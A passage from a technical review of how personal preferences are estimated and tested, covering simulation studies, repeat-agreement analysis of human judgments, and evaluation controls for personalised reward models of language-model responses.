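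The simulated task was also easier than a real one. Revelt and Train gave the estimator the true mean and standard deviation of each taste, which an analyst would have to estimate, and the tastes were normally distributed, as the estimator assumed. The calculation itself could still add error. Using 100 draws of possible tastes instead of 1,000 raised the error after 50 choices from 0.244 to about 0.255, because few of the 100 draws fell close to any one customer's tastes.

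### Pooled, separate, grouped and hierarchical models

*Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models* (Andrews, Ansari and Currim, 2002) compared the main approaches on the same simulated consumers. In each dataset, 150 consumers rated 18 or 27 product descriptions that combined six features. The consumers belonged to two or three groups with different average tastes, and tastes varied a little within each group. Random error made up either 5% or 35% of the variance in the ratings.

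One approach was a finite mixture, which assumes a few groups of people and gives each group its own utilities. A person's estimated utilities are the average of the groups' utilities, weighted by the probability that the person belongs to each group. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the estimated utilities. The true utilities had a standard deviation of 1.132 across people.

| Model | All conditions | 5% noise | 35% noise |
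|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 1.134 | 1.143 | 1.125 |
| Separate model for each person | 0.784 | 0.396 | 1.173 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 0.326 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Finite mixture | 0.297 | 0.279 | 0.314 |

In the noisier condition, separate models were slightly further from consumers' true utilities than a single model for everyone. An analyst with real data could easily have missed this, because the separate models explained 81% of the variance in the noisy ratings, more than any other model. Only 65% of that variance came from the consumers' utilities. Each separate model had 13 numbers to be estimated from as few as 18 ratings, so it also fitted the noise. With 27 ratings, the separate models' average error fell from 0.84 to 0.73.

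Hierarchical Bayes and finite mixtures did not differ significantly overall. The finite mixture was better when noise was high, when there were three groups and when the groups were far apart, while hierarchical Bayes was slightly better when noise was low. But the artificial population suited the finite mixture because tastes varied little within each group, with a standard deviation of only 0.22 or 0.32. Placing each person in the right group and ignoring differences within it would therefore leave an error of about 0.27, and the finite mixture came close to that. With 5% noise, hierarchical Bayes had an error below 0.27, so it must have found some of the differences within groups.

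Andrews and colleagues also generated some datasets in which everyone belonged to one group. The finite mixture's error on these was 0.268, almost equal to the true utilities' standard deviation of 0.269, so it captured almost nothing about how individuals differed. A version of hierarchical Bayes with a heavy-tailed population distribution reduced the error to 0.214. The finite mixture also underestimated how extreme people's utilities were, because its estimates can't fall outside the range of the groups' own utilities. The true utilities spanned 3.24 on average, the hierarchical estimates 2.91 and the finite-mixture estimates 2.00.

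The hierarchical model did well here even though it assumed a single-peaked population. In the earlier example, a normal prior badly misjudged a minority after five comparisons, but eighteen ratings carry far more information, so the assumed shape has less influence. A follow-up simulation, *An Empirical Comparison of Logit Choice Models with Discrete versus Continuous Representations* (2002), used household purchases instead of ratings. Models with continuous taste distributions and models with discrete groups again recovered households' tastes about equally well, except when each household had made few purchases. The continuous models then performed "very poorly", which is a reason for caution about random-effects models fitted to short histories. Revelt and Train's estimates improved even after one choice, but their estimator already had the correct population distribution.

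### Preferences planted in language-model data

The personal terms in Reward Basis Decomposition, the low-rank model with a separate population term, did not improve its results on the real PRISM and Community Alignment data. Either those data contain little personal taste of the kind the model can represent, or the method fails to find it. To check the second possibility, Eldagla and colleagues ran simulations in which they set the preferences themselves.

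The researchers first created 60 artificial people, called personas. Each persona liked a few of ten concepts, disliked a few others and ignored the rest. A language model wrote 20 responses to each of 60 prompts, including responses that were high and low in every concept, and the personas made 14,400 comparisons among them. All the personas judged the same responses. If each had judged responses written for it, a single shared direction could have scored well just by detecting which persona a response was written for.

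On prompts not used for fitting, a persona's own estimated direction predicted 91% of comparisons correctly. A single direction fitted to all personas predicted 52%, and the direction of another persona chosen at random predicted about 58%. These figures come from a single split of the data, but over four runs a persona's own direction outperformed another's by an average of 40 percentage points.

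Eldagla and colleagues also checked whether each estimated direction was closer to that persona's true direction than to any other persona's. Across runs that varied how much the personas differed, this was true for only about half of the personas. Accuracy can still be high because it depends only on which response in a pair scores higher, and two quite different directions can agree on nearly every pair. On Community Alignment, for example, population terms fitted to two separate halves of the annotators had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, but their scores for held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92. The 91% accuracy is therefore good evidence that the method can predict a persona's choices among responses of this type, but much weaker evidence that it has found what the persona cares about. The difference could matter if a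 developer trained a language model to raise the estimated utility, since training might change responses in ways that the test pairs never varied.

The test also used favorable data. It had about 240 comparisons per persona, including those for testing. The study's Community Alignment annotators gave about as many, but PRISM participants gave only about a tenth of that. The personas always chose the response with the higher planted utility, and Eldagla and colleagues dropped pairs on which a persona was nearly indifferent. The true directions therefore predicted 100% of the answers, which no model could do for people whose answers contain response noise.

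The second test used 15 comparisons per person and the embeddings of real PRISM responses. Eldagla and colleagues divided people into two groups with opposite tastes along one direction. In every comparison, they removed any existing difference between the two responses along that direction and added a difference of fixed size, whose sign depended on the group. Held-out accuracy was 54% with nothing added and 83% when the added difference was half as long as the median difference between real responses. With that addition, a direction fitted to each person was right 88% of the time, compared with 57% for one fitted to everyone.

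Fifteen comparisons were enough because each person's answers only had to show which side of one axis that person was on, and the planted difference along that axis was large. If a difference between two embeddings were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, its typical size along any one direction would be 1/64 of its length. The planted difference was half the median length, or about 32 times as large. This ratio is only a rough guide, because real embeddings are less even. Making the planted difference eight times larger still left accuracy at 83%, which suggests that the method could gain little from a stronger difference. Eldagla and colleagues reported no results for strengths between zero and the smaller planted difference, where ordinary tastes are more likely to lie.

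People may also differ in many small ways instead of one large one, and 15 comparisons provide much less information about each of ten tastes than about a single one. The planted tests make it unlikely that the method overlooked a sharp division of PRISM participants into two camps. But as Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge, it may still have missed weaker preferences or preferences that the embeddings represent differently.

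### Using backgrounds to separate taste from carelessness

The planted tests had no careless answers, so they could not show whether a method mistakes carelessness for taste. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated both. Its model applies to labels, such as whether a message is polite, instead of comparisons. Each item has one true label for each background group, such as men or women. Each annotator gives their group's label with their own probability θ, and otherwise answers carelessly from their own distribution, which does not depend on the item. The model can attribute a difference to the group when several women give a label that differs from the men's, but it can only attribute one woman's difference from the other women to carelessness.

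The main simulation had 150 annotators, 80% of them in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of 500 items received five labels, so an annotator labelled about 17 items on average. The groups had opposite true labels on some items, and the share of these divisive items ranged from none to all. Methods that assume one true label per item became less accurate about the minority's opinions as that share rose, while NUTMEG recovered most of them and remained accurate about the majority. NUTMEG's estimates of how often annotators answered carefully had a correlation of 0.81 with the true rates, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model without groups.

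Small groups' opinions were harder to estimate in a second simulation, where a fifth of the items were divisive and annotators were careless 10% of the time. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy on its opinions, though copying the majority's true labels would already give 80%. When the minority made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough to reach 92%. Much of this difficulty comes from assigning labels at random, which would leave about 59% of items with no label from a 10% minority at five labels per item, and about 21% at 15.

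NUTMEG's estimates of how much the groups disagreed were also inaccurate when true disagreement was very rare or very common. The estimates were too high when disagreement was rare, and carelessness made this error worse, because a few careless labels from the minority can look like a minority opinion. Researchers who use NUTMEG on groups with nearly identical views could therefore find a difference that doesn't exist.

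A more basic limitation is that everyone in a simulated group had the same opinions, as the model assumes. Real people disagree within groups. Suppose an annotator sincerely disagrees with their group on a third of two-label items. If careless answers are equally likely to be either label, this person agrees with the group as often as someone who answers carelessly two thirds of the time, so the model would give them a θ of about one third.

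Ivey and colleagues used NUTMEG to clean real labels before training text classifiers. They judged each classifier by how closely it matched the labels that new annotators from each group gave. For politeness, cleaning with NUTMEG produced better classifiers than using every raw label or assuming one true label per item. No method had a significant advantage for offensiveness. They suggest that judgments of offensiveness in these data did not vary systematically with background. For instance, some annotators objected to swearing in an encouraging message and others did not.

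### Language models as simulated people

Personalisation researchers often use a different kind of simulation, in which a language model plays the user and nobody specifies a utility function. The model generates preferences from a description of a person, and whether they resemble that person's own is an empirical question.

*PRISM-X* could test simulated rankings directly against real ones because its participants had ranked the same four chatbots. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, each participant's demographic details, description of how an AI should behave and account of their values. GPT-4o then ranked the chatbots, in one condition after reading the participant's conversations with them and in the other after holding its own. The comparison covered 1,855 sets of rankings from 497 people.

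| | Correlation with average human preferences | Pairs of chatbots ranked the same way as the participant | Same favourite as the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reading the participant's conversations | 0.99 | 61% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 56% | 32.3% |
| Participant's own ratings against their own ranking | – | 78% | 68.8% |
| Random ranking | – | 50% | 25% |

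The middle column converts the rank correlations Kirk and colleagues report (0.22, 0.11 and 0.57) into shares of pairs. The simulated users reproduced average preferences almost perfectly but were far worse at predicting those of a particular person. Always naming the most popular chatbot would have matched the participant's favourite about a third of the time, according to the odds Kirk and colleagues fitted to the human rankings. GPT-4o did no better than this when it held its own conversations.

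Averages can be accurate even when individual predictions are poor, because many errors cancel out. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first chatbot in its input best 44.9% of the time and the last one best 7.2% of the time. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so this bias had little effect on the chatbots' average ranks, but it could easily change any one simulated person's ranking. The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 were also calculated from only four chatbots. When GPT-4o read the human conversations instead, it reversed the top two, ranking the chatbot trained on everyone's pooled answers above the personalised one. Participants had slightly favoured the personalised one, so the simulation was wrong about whether personal training added anything.

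The simulated users also behaved differently from real participants in conversation. Their messages varied much less from one user to the next, and they preferred general policy topics such as universal basic income to divisive ones such as abortion. Their tendency to flatter and agree with the chatbot averaged 3.41 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.18 for real participants. A personalisation method tested on such users faces a narrower range of requests than real people would make.

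These results come from one older model given simple instructions. Kirk and colleagues point to newer simulators trained specifically to imitate people, which may predict individuals better. They also note that researchers typically evaluate personalisation methods, including P-DPO, on simulated users. A method could learn a simulated user's ranking perfectly from a few answers and still predict the preferences of the person being simulated poorly. With the better of the two simulations here, such a method would order 61% of pairs as that person did, while the person's own ratings would order about 78% correctly.

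## Asking the same person again: how much of an answer is stable

Researchers can't directly observe a real person's utilities, but they can ask that person the same question twice. If people disagree with one another more often than they contradict themselves, the extra disagreement comes from lasting differences between them.

### Separating taste from noise

Suppose a person chooses A over B with probability p every time they compare the two. Both of two answers are A with probability p², and both are B with probability (1 − p)², so the chance that they match is

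p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p + 2p²

Repeat agreement is the average of this over everybody. If m is the average of p, two different people chosen at random agree with probability 1 − 2m + 2m². Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves twice the average of p² minus twice m², which is twice the variance of p:

repeat agreement − agreement between people = 2 × variance of p between people

In a study with many comparisons, the variance is an average over them, and both figures on the left must cover the same comparisons. The equation restates the result of Saravanan and colleagues in terms of agreement instead of disagreement. In the earlier example where 90% of answers are A, two people agree 82% of the time in both populations. Repeat agreement is 100% in the population with firm tastes, which gives a variance of 0.09, and 82% in the population where everyone is alike, which gives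 a variance of zero.

Dividing the difference by the share of pairs of people who disagree gives the proportion of the variance in single answers that comes from stable disagreement. In the example, the proportion is 18/18, or 1, in the first population and 0 in the second.

As before, the two answers must be independent given the person's tastes. A mood that lasts from one answer to the next makes noise look like taste, just as memory does. The formula also assumes that tastes don't change. If they do, the difference on the left equals twice the covariance between people's old and new values of p, so it measures only the disagreement between people that lasted. A longer gap between the questions reduces the effect of memory but gives tastes more time to change.

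### Repeated comparisons of language-model responses

Few studies ask the same person to compare the same language-model responses twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) did so while investigating whether chatbots should use what they remember about a person. Its 87 participants compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. A language model wrote one response in each pair with access to the participant's personal memories and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

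| First answer | Same response preferred again | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The sample is very small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval around 68% would run from about 57% to 77%, and answers from the same person are probably not independent. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but it is only about 1.4 standard errors. The figures may also be lower than in a survey that forces a choice, because participants could answer "about the same", and moving from a slight preference to a tie counts as a changed answer. In the main part of the study, 18% of the judgments were ties.

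We can't separate taste from noise in these data, because each participant judged responses to their own queries and nobody else judged the same pairs. Agreement rates from other studies can't reliably supply the missing figure, because they depend on what people are judging. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites agreement between people of 63% for comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, and of 73–77% for text summaries. Subtracting 75% from 68% would give a negative variance, which is impossible, so the summaries must have been easier to judge consistently than the responses in the memory study.

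Broukhim and colleagues also asked new people to rate responses from PRISM. Among those who read the responses, differences between responses explained only about 24% of the variance in individual ratings. The other 76% combines personal taste, differences in how harshly people rate, and response noise. Separating these would require asking the same people to rate the same responses again.

### What repeat agreement implies for accuracy

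Even a perfect model of a person can't predict every answer if the person is inconsistent. It does best by predicting the more likely answer to each comparison. If that answer has probability q, the model is right with probability q, while two answers from the person match with probability q² + (1 − q)².

Repeat agreement of 68% is compatible with different levels of accuracy. At one extreme, noise affects every comparison equally, and the person gives their more likely answer 80% of the time. Two answers then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and the model's accuracy is 80%. At the other extreme, the person is certain about 36% of the comparisons and tosses a coin for the other 64%. Their answers match on all of the first group and half of the second, which is again 68% overall, but the model is right only 68% of the time.

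No other pattern of noise gives a result outside this range. When q is between 0.5 and 1, q² + (1 − q)² is never larger than q, so a perfect model's accuracy is at least as high as repeat agreement. The curve also bends upwards, which means that for a given repeat agreement r, accuracy is highest when q is the same everywhere:

r ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2r − 1))/2

The range does not account for sampling error. If repeat agreement is between 57% and 77%, the limit on accuracy could be between 57% and 87%.

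The accuracy ceiling is therefore at least as high as repeat agreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compares its model's accuracy of 72.8% on strong preferences with the repeat agreement of 73.9%, and describes the model as approaching human consistency. By the formula, a perfect predictor would be right between 74% and 85% of the time, so the model could be anywhere from 1 to 12 points below the ceiling.

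Narrowing the range would take at least four answers to each comparison. A third answer doesn't help, because the chance that all three match is 52% in both extreme cases. With four answers, the chance that all match is 41% if noise is spread evenly and 44% if it is concentrated on some comparisons. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,300 comparisons, each answered four times.

Agreement between people is sometimes used as a ceiling too. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. But by the same calculation, a model that makes the same prediction for everyone on a given pair could match an individual expert's answer up to 83%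 of the time. If the experts disagreed because of stable tastes, a perfect personal model could predict all of their answers.

### Larger studies with repeated questions

The best data for the formula come from moral choices. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a single available kidney. Their larger study analysed answers from 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and features varied to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers expected people to agree almost unanimously on three of the pairs and to disagree on the other three.

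| Pair | Answers for patient A | Answers matching the person's usual choice | Repeat agreement | Agreement between people | Stable share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98% | 98% | About 0% |
| Controversial, first | 63.2% | 85.8% | 79% | 53% | 54% |
| Controversial, second | 52.9% | 86.4% | 80% | 50% | 59% |
| Controversial, third | 71.9% | 87.9% | 82% | 60% | 55% |

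The last three columns are approximated from the averages and standard deviations in the paper. On the controversial pairs, a little over half of the variance in single answers was stable over the two-week study. This is strong evidence that people have lasting differences in taste, although some people may have recognised the pairs after seeing them up to 20 times. The uncontroversial pair had the highest repeat agreement but no measurable difference in taste between people, so high repeat agreement alone isn't evidence that a personal model would help.

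People differ less on ordinary pairs than on pairs chosen to divide them. Boerstler and colleagues fitted models to people's answers and used them to predict choices for every possible pair of patients. Logistic models fitted to two sessions with the same person agreed on 83% of the pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 78%. Part of the disagreement came from fitting each model to only one session. When the answers came from an artificial person who always followed a fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed only 89% of the time. The gap between 83% and 78% probably understates differences in taste, because the models used to compare people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and so contain less fitting error.

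Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated this kind of study with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. If everyone departed from it equally often, two answers from the same person would match 89% of the time at the lower rate and 68% at the higher. The 68% equals the overall result of the memory study, but it comes from one of the harder moral choices.

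The study also tested whether tastes stay the same. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found that two models of the same person agreed slightly less when more time had passed between the sessions (correlation −0.12). For the 153 people who were less stable both in their repeated answers and in their fitted models, predictions from three of the first four sessions became less accurate over time. Other participants gradually based their decisions on fewer features. They may have worked out what mattered to them or been tired, and Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't show which.

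Asking about a preference can also change it. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count when the interviewer asked for their reasons. The second answer might be a better guide to what the person would want after reflection, in which case averaging it with the first would be a mistake.

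People are also inconsistent when they label text. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed language-processing research in *Consistency is Key* and found that papers rarely report whether annotators agree with themselves. When they had annotators label the same items again in four language tasks, many of the labels changed. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie et al., 2023), an earlier experiment on hate speech, also found repeat agreement significantly lower than researchers usually assume. Both studies are evidence against treating all variation in labels as differences between annotators.

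### Consistency in PRISM-X

*PRISM-X* has far more participants than the memory study, but its consistency figures compare participants' slider ratings of four chatbots with their rankings of the same chatbots. As reported earlier, Kirk and colleagues found that the two methods put 78% of pairs in the same order, which corresponds to a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.57, and gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time.

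Participants gave both answers in the same sitting, about conversations they had just finished. They could remember one answer while giving the other, which would make them look more consistent than if they had been asked again on another day. But a slider and a ranking are different tasks, and switching between them can cause inconsistencies that repeating the same question would not. The figures could therefore be higher or lower than true repeat agreement.

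People's answers depended on how they were asked. Their ratings and the amounts they said they would pay for a subscription agreed on the best chatbot 72.3% of the time. Stated preferences matched behaviour, such as which chatbot a participant wrote to first, only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

We also can't use the formula to work out how much of the variance in favourites came from taste, because each participant judged their own conversations. A chatbot may have given one person a good answer and another a bad one, so the two could choose different favourites even if their tastes were identical. This may partly explain why, under the odds Kirk and colleagues fitted to the rankings, two random participants would share a favourite only about 27% of the time, which looks very low next to 68.8%.

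Participants' written preferences seemed much more stable. In 2023 they had described how they wanted an AI system to behave. When Kirk and colleagues showed them these descriptions again in 2025, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that the descriptions still applied, even though the share of the group using language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Given the chance to edit their descriptions, 46.8% did, but the edits were small on average. Of the specific wishes in the descriptions, only personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

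The 92% figure is weaker evidence of stable personal taste than it looks. People may agree with a statement because they recognise it as their own, and many would endorse a stranger's request for honest and accurate answers. Showing participants someone else's description would test whether their agreement is specific to their own. A person can also hold a general principle for years and still hesitate over which of two responses satisfies it better.

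### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that many of the answers used to train language models don't reflect a genuine preference. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political questions again, their answers to some of them were only weakly related to their earlier answers. He concluded that many people had no real opinion on those questions. Survey researchers call answers given without a real opinion non-attitudes. Other research shows that people often construct a preference when asked for one, from whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues say researchers should check that a stable preference exists before trying to personalise a model to it.

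Their first evidence is from PRISM. They found 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They then examined 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. One participant had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes and 14 to be preferences constructed on the spot.

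Ghafouri and colleagues selected these 44 cases from pairs of repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points, so the average difference of 35 points is a poor guide to typical consistency. The PRISM researchers' own set of identical responses, which also happens to contain 44 cases, had an average difference of 5.8 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified their cases by whether they could imagine a reason for preferring one rating to another, and they acknowledge that this can't establish how common non-attitudes are.

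Using slider ratings to judge the reliability of comparisons has another problem. PRISM participants rated responses next to one another, so the same greeting might have scored 10 beside three better greetings and 100 beside three worse ones. The score could therefore change even if the participant's order of preference stayed the same.

For the PluriHarms dataset, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs of these prompts to be equivalent requests in different words. An annotator's ratings of an equivalent pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request that mentioned boron levels instead.

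This is good evidence that wording affects judgments, but not all of the variation is instability in individuals. The first reactor prompt's average rating was 15 points higher than the second's, so annotators as a group reacted to the wording. The paper also gives a higher rate of inconsistency, 35.7%, which counts every difference of at least 15 points between similar prompts. This count includes four pairs that the researchers thought should receive different ratings. Of the 240 differences counted, over 100 were in the direction they expected.

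The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency and won't average out. Another possible explanation is that annotators who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. If so, removing inconsistent annotators would exclude some people who use more of the scale and make the remaining group look stricter than the population.

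### Variable answers as weak preferences

Inconsistent answers can still contain information about taste. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose utility for A is 1.1 higher than for B is predicted to choose A about 75% of the time and B the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that treating such answers as a weak preference is often right.

The kidney studies support this interpretation. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much priority each person gave to each patient, and people were more consistent when the gap in priority was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.54 on the controversial pairs. They first put everyone's weights on the same overall scale, so the correlation doesn't arise just because erratic people are fitted with smaller weights. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7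 seconds on the most evenly divided pair, compared with 9.1 seconds for their other answers. Participants also had to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

If we treat variable answers as weak preferences, indifference is the limiting case, with a utility gap of zero and a 50% chance of choosing either option. Knowing that a person is indifferent is useful, and discarding inconsistent answers would leave mostly the comparisons people feel strongly about, making them seem more opinionated than they are. But a few answers per person aren't enough to distinguish a random choice from a firm one, which is a reason to shrink personal terms strongly.

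This doesn't deal with variation that follows a pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues object that even models with extra parameters for annotators and items would treat quite different problems as amounts of noise. Someone who always chooses the response on the right has no preference between the texts, but if a survey repeats each comparison in the same positions, their repeat agreement is 100%. Broukhim and colleagues found a position bias in which people rated the response they saw second slightly higher. Swapping the positions when repeating the question would reveal such a bias as inconsistent answers, and rewording the prompt would do the same for reactions to particular words.

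Repeating a question also can't reveal whether annotators interpret it differently, the problem described earlier. If one annotator consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, the formula counts all of their disagreement as taste. That might be correct for a chatbot that serves each of them separately, since one may want information and the other support. But if both want the same thing and only understood the instructions differently, a personal model would predict their labels accurately but give at least one of them worse responses. Asking them to compare the same responses again with "helpful" defined would show whether they still disagree.

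## Predicting held-out comparisons of language-model responses

Researchers usually test a personalised reward model on held-out comparisons, counting how often it assigns higher utility to the response the person preferred. Guessing scores 50%, and even a perfect model scores below 100% because people are inconsistent. The test needs no repeated questions, so researchers can run it on existing datasets such as PRISM. But a model can predict individuals' choices well just by learning what most people like, and few published results rule out this explanation.

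### Controls for shared preferences

Many papers compare a personalised model with an untuned one, meaning an existing reward model that nobody has adjusted to the new data. The gain in accuracy has two parts:

gain over untuned model = (population-only accuracy − untuned accuracy) + (full accuracy − population-only accuracy)

Only the last bracket measures what the personal terms contribute. Suppose an untuned model favours long responses, but everyone in a new dataset prefers short ones. The untuned model predicts 60% of their answers correctly, while a low-rank model fitted to the dataset gives every person weights that favour brevity and predicts 70%. The improvement looks like successful personalisation, although everyone has the same taste.

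The population-only control sets every personal term to zero and leaves the rest of the fitted model unchanged. In the example, accuracy stays at 70%, so the whole gain comes from the population term. With LoRe or PAL, researchers can give everyone the average weights instead. A separately trained pooled model is a weaker control because it may also differ in its penalty, learning rate or training time.

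The population-only control, which removes the personal terms, can mislead if fitting puts a shared preference into those terms. If everyone's personal term contains the same liking for brevity, removing the terms lowers accuracy even though nobody differs. The other-person control, which predicts one person's answers with somebody else's personal term, reveals this problem because the other person's term predicts just as well. But a personal term that predicts better than somebody else's isn't enough to justify personalisation. A noisy personal term might give 66% accuracy for the person it was fitted to and 63% for somebody else, so it contains some real information about that person. If the population term gives 67%, it is still the better choice.

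### Keeping related comparisons together

Held-out comparisons also have to be new to the model. When a Community Alignment annotator picks one response out of four, the choice becomes three comparisons with the same winner. If researchers randomly assign 60% of comparisons to training, the winner of a held-out comparison has an 84% chance of also winning a comparison in the training set. A model can then predict the held-out answer by memorizing the winning response, without learning what the person likes. Researchers can prevent this by keeping all comparisons from a turn together in either training or testing. Keeping whole conversations together is stricter, because later turns continue the same topic and contain the earlier text.

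Overlap between the test comparisons and the data used to develop a model can raise its accuracy considerably. Chen and colleagues, who developed PAL, found that 58% of the test comparisons in a dataset of generated images also appeared in the data used to develop PickScore, another reward model. PickScore correctly predicted 74.2% of those comparisons and 68.0% of the others. An untuned model did worse on the overlapping comparisons than on the rest (58.6% against 62.6%), so they weren't easier.

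### Published gains

The table compares several personalised models with a baseline, which is the more accurate of the untuned and pooled models. Accuracies are averaged over training participants and new people, except for PAL's, which are for new people only. VRF is the variational factorization model and MRM is Meta Reward Modeling. The MRM figures come from *PerSPL*, which reran MRM's released code.

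| Method | Data | Preferences | Comparisons per training participant / new person | Baseline | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | TL;DR | Planted | Not comparable / 10 | 55.4% | 91.6% |
| VRF | PersonalLLM | Simulated | 45 / 9 | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| PerSPL | HelpSteer2 | Simulated from human ratings | 50 / 10 | 67.2% | 71.4% |
| VRF | TL;DR | Human | 150 / 50 | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| MRM | TL;DR | Human | 100 / 50 | 64.5% | 69.9% |
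| PerSPL | TL;DR | Human | 100 / 50 | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| VRF | PRISM | Human | 9 / 10 | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| MRM | Chatbot Arena | Human | 25 / 12 | 79.2% | 78.9% |
| PerSPL | Chatbot Arena | Human | 25 / 12 | 79.2% | 82.0% |

None of these results includes a population-only control. PAL achieved by far the largest gain, on data in which researchers planted the preferences, so we know that people differ and how.

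The original TL;DR dataset contains human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts, but Chen and colleagues used a version with artificial preferences, in which most people prefer the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. PAL needed ten comparisons from a new person to identify which group they belonged to. It beat P-DPO by 36 percentage points for new people, but the comparison favors PAL because P-DPO uses no answers from new people.

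For human judgments of images, PAL scored 70.5% on comparisons without overlap, and PickScore scored 68.0%. Chen and colleagues report that PAL beat earlier models even with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same utilities, so that gain can't have come from personalisation. They suggest that datasets collected under strict rubrics contain little personal taste, because annotators apply the rubric instead of their own preferences. When they added red and blue filters to the images and invented two groups, one that liked red and one that liked blue, PAL scored 95.2% and a pooled model scored 75.4%.

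The simulated people in PersonalLLM suit low-rank models particularly well because each person's utility function is a weighted average of ten existing reward models, and they never contradict themselves. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports a gain of 4.9 points over a pooled model on the most diverse version of this dataset. It also shows that shrinking new people towards indifference instead of the population average can make predictions much worse. PReF, which does this, predicted 94.4% of answers from training participants but only 81.1% from new people who had given nine answers each. The pooled model predicted 90.5% for the new people.

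### Gains over separate models

Dong and colleagues found that a shared model with learned user embeddings was up to 6% more accurate than a separate reward model fitted to each person. This gain measures the benefit of using other people's data, which could be large even if everybody had the same taste. The evidence for personal terms comes from their comparison with a pooled model, which performed much worse on two synthetic datasets. One dataset simulated people as six combinations of opposing style preferences, and the other used eight reward models as the people. They did not report a population-only control.

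On human TL;DR judgments from the five most active annotators, all the methods performed about equally well except one, which showed a language model a few of the person's past choices and did worse. The dataset has about 36,000 comparisons per annotator, so scarce data can't explain the similar results. Dong and colleagues point out that the majority's answer already matched each annotator's answer 81–87% of the time, which left little room for personal models to improve. In the dataset built from eight reward models, the match with the majority ranged from 33% to 93%. For the reward model at 33%, the pooled model failed badly and separate models did much better.

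These results therefore don't show how well the methods work with a few comparisons per person. Dong and colleagues did test new people, again synthetic, with 30 to 300 comparisons each. A method trained to adapt quickly performed nearly as well as separate models trained on the full data.

### Human comparisons with few labels

The gain on PRISM is the most relevant to this question, because participants supplied only about nine comparisons each. VRF beat the pooled model by 1.7 points, which is several times the variation between training runs, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. Each pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-rated responses in a turn, so no turn supplied several overlapping comparisons.

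But VRF's gain over the pooled model may not come from personalization. VRF's training loss makes its predictions more cautious when its basis functions disagree, whereas the pooled model was trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. With the ordinary loss, VRF's accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the pooled model's 60.1%. Changing the loss therefore had about twice as much effect as the whole gain. VRF's advantage over PAL was also largest, at 1.9 points, when new people had given only one comparison. One comparison reveals little about a person, so either PAL overfitted to it or VRF had learned better shared preferences. Giving every person the same average weights in the fitted VRF model would show how much of its accuracy comes from personalization.

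VRF also gave more realistic probabilities than the pooled model, as measured by log loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.693. On PRISM, VRF scored 0.635. The pooled model scored 0.686, barely better than always predicting 50% despite its 60% accuracy, because it often gave high probabilities to responses people didn't choose. If it had made the same predictions but given each a probability of 60%, its log loss would have been 0.673. Correcting overconfidence, which doesn't require any information about individuals, could therefore account for at least a quarter of VRF's improvement.

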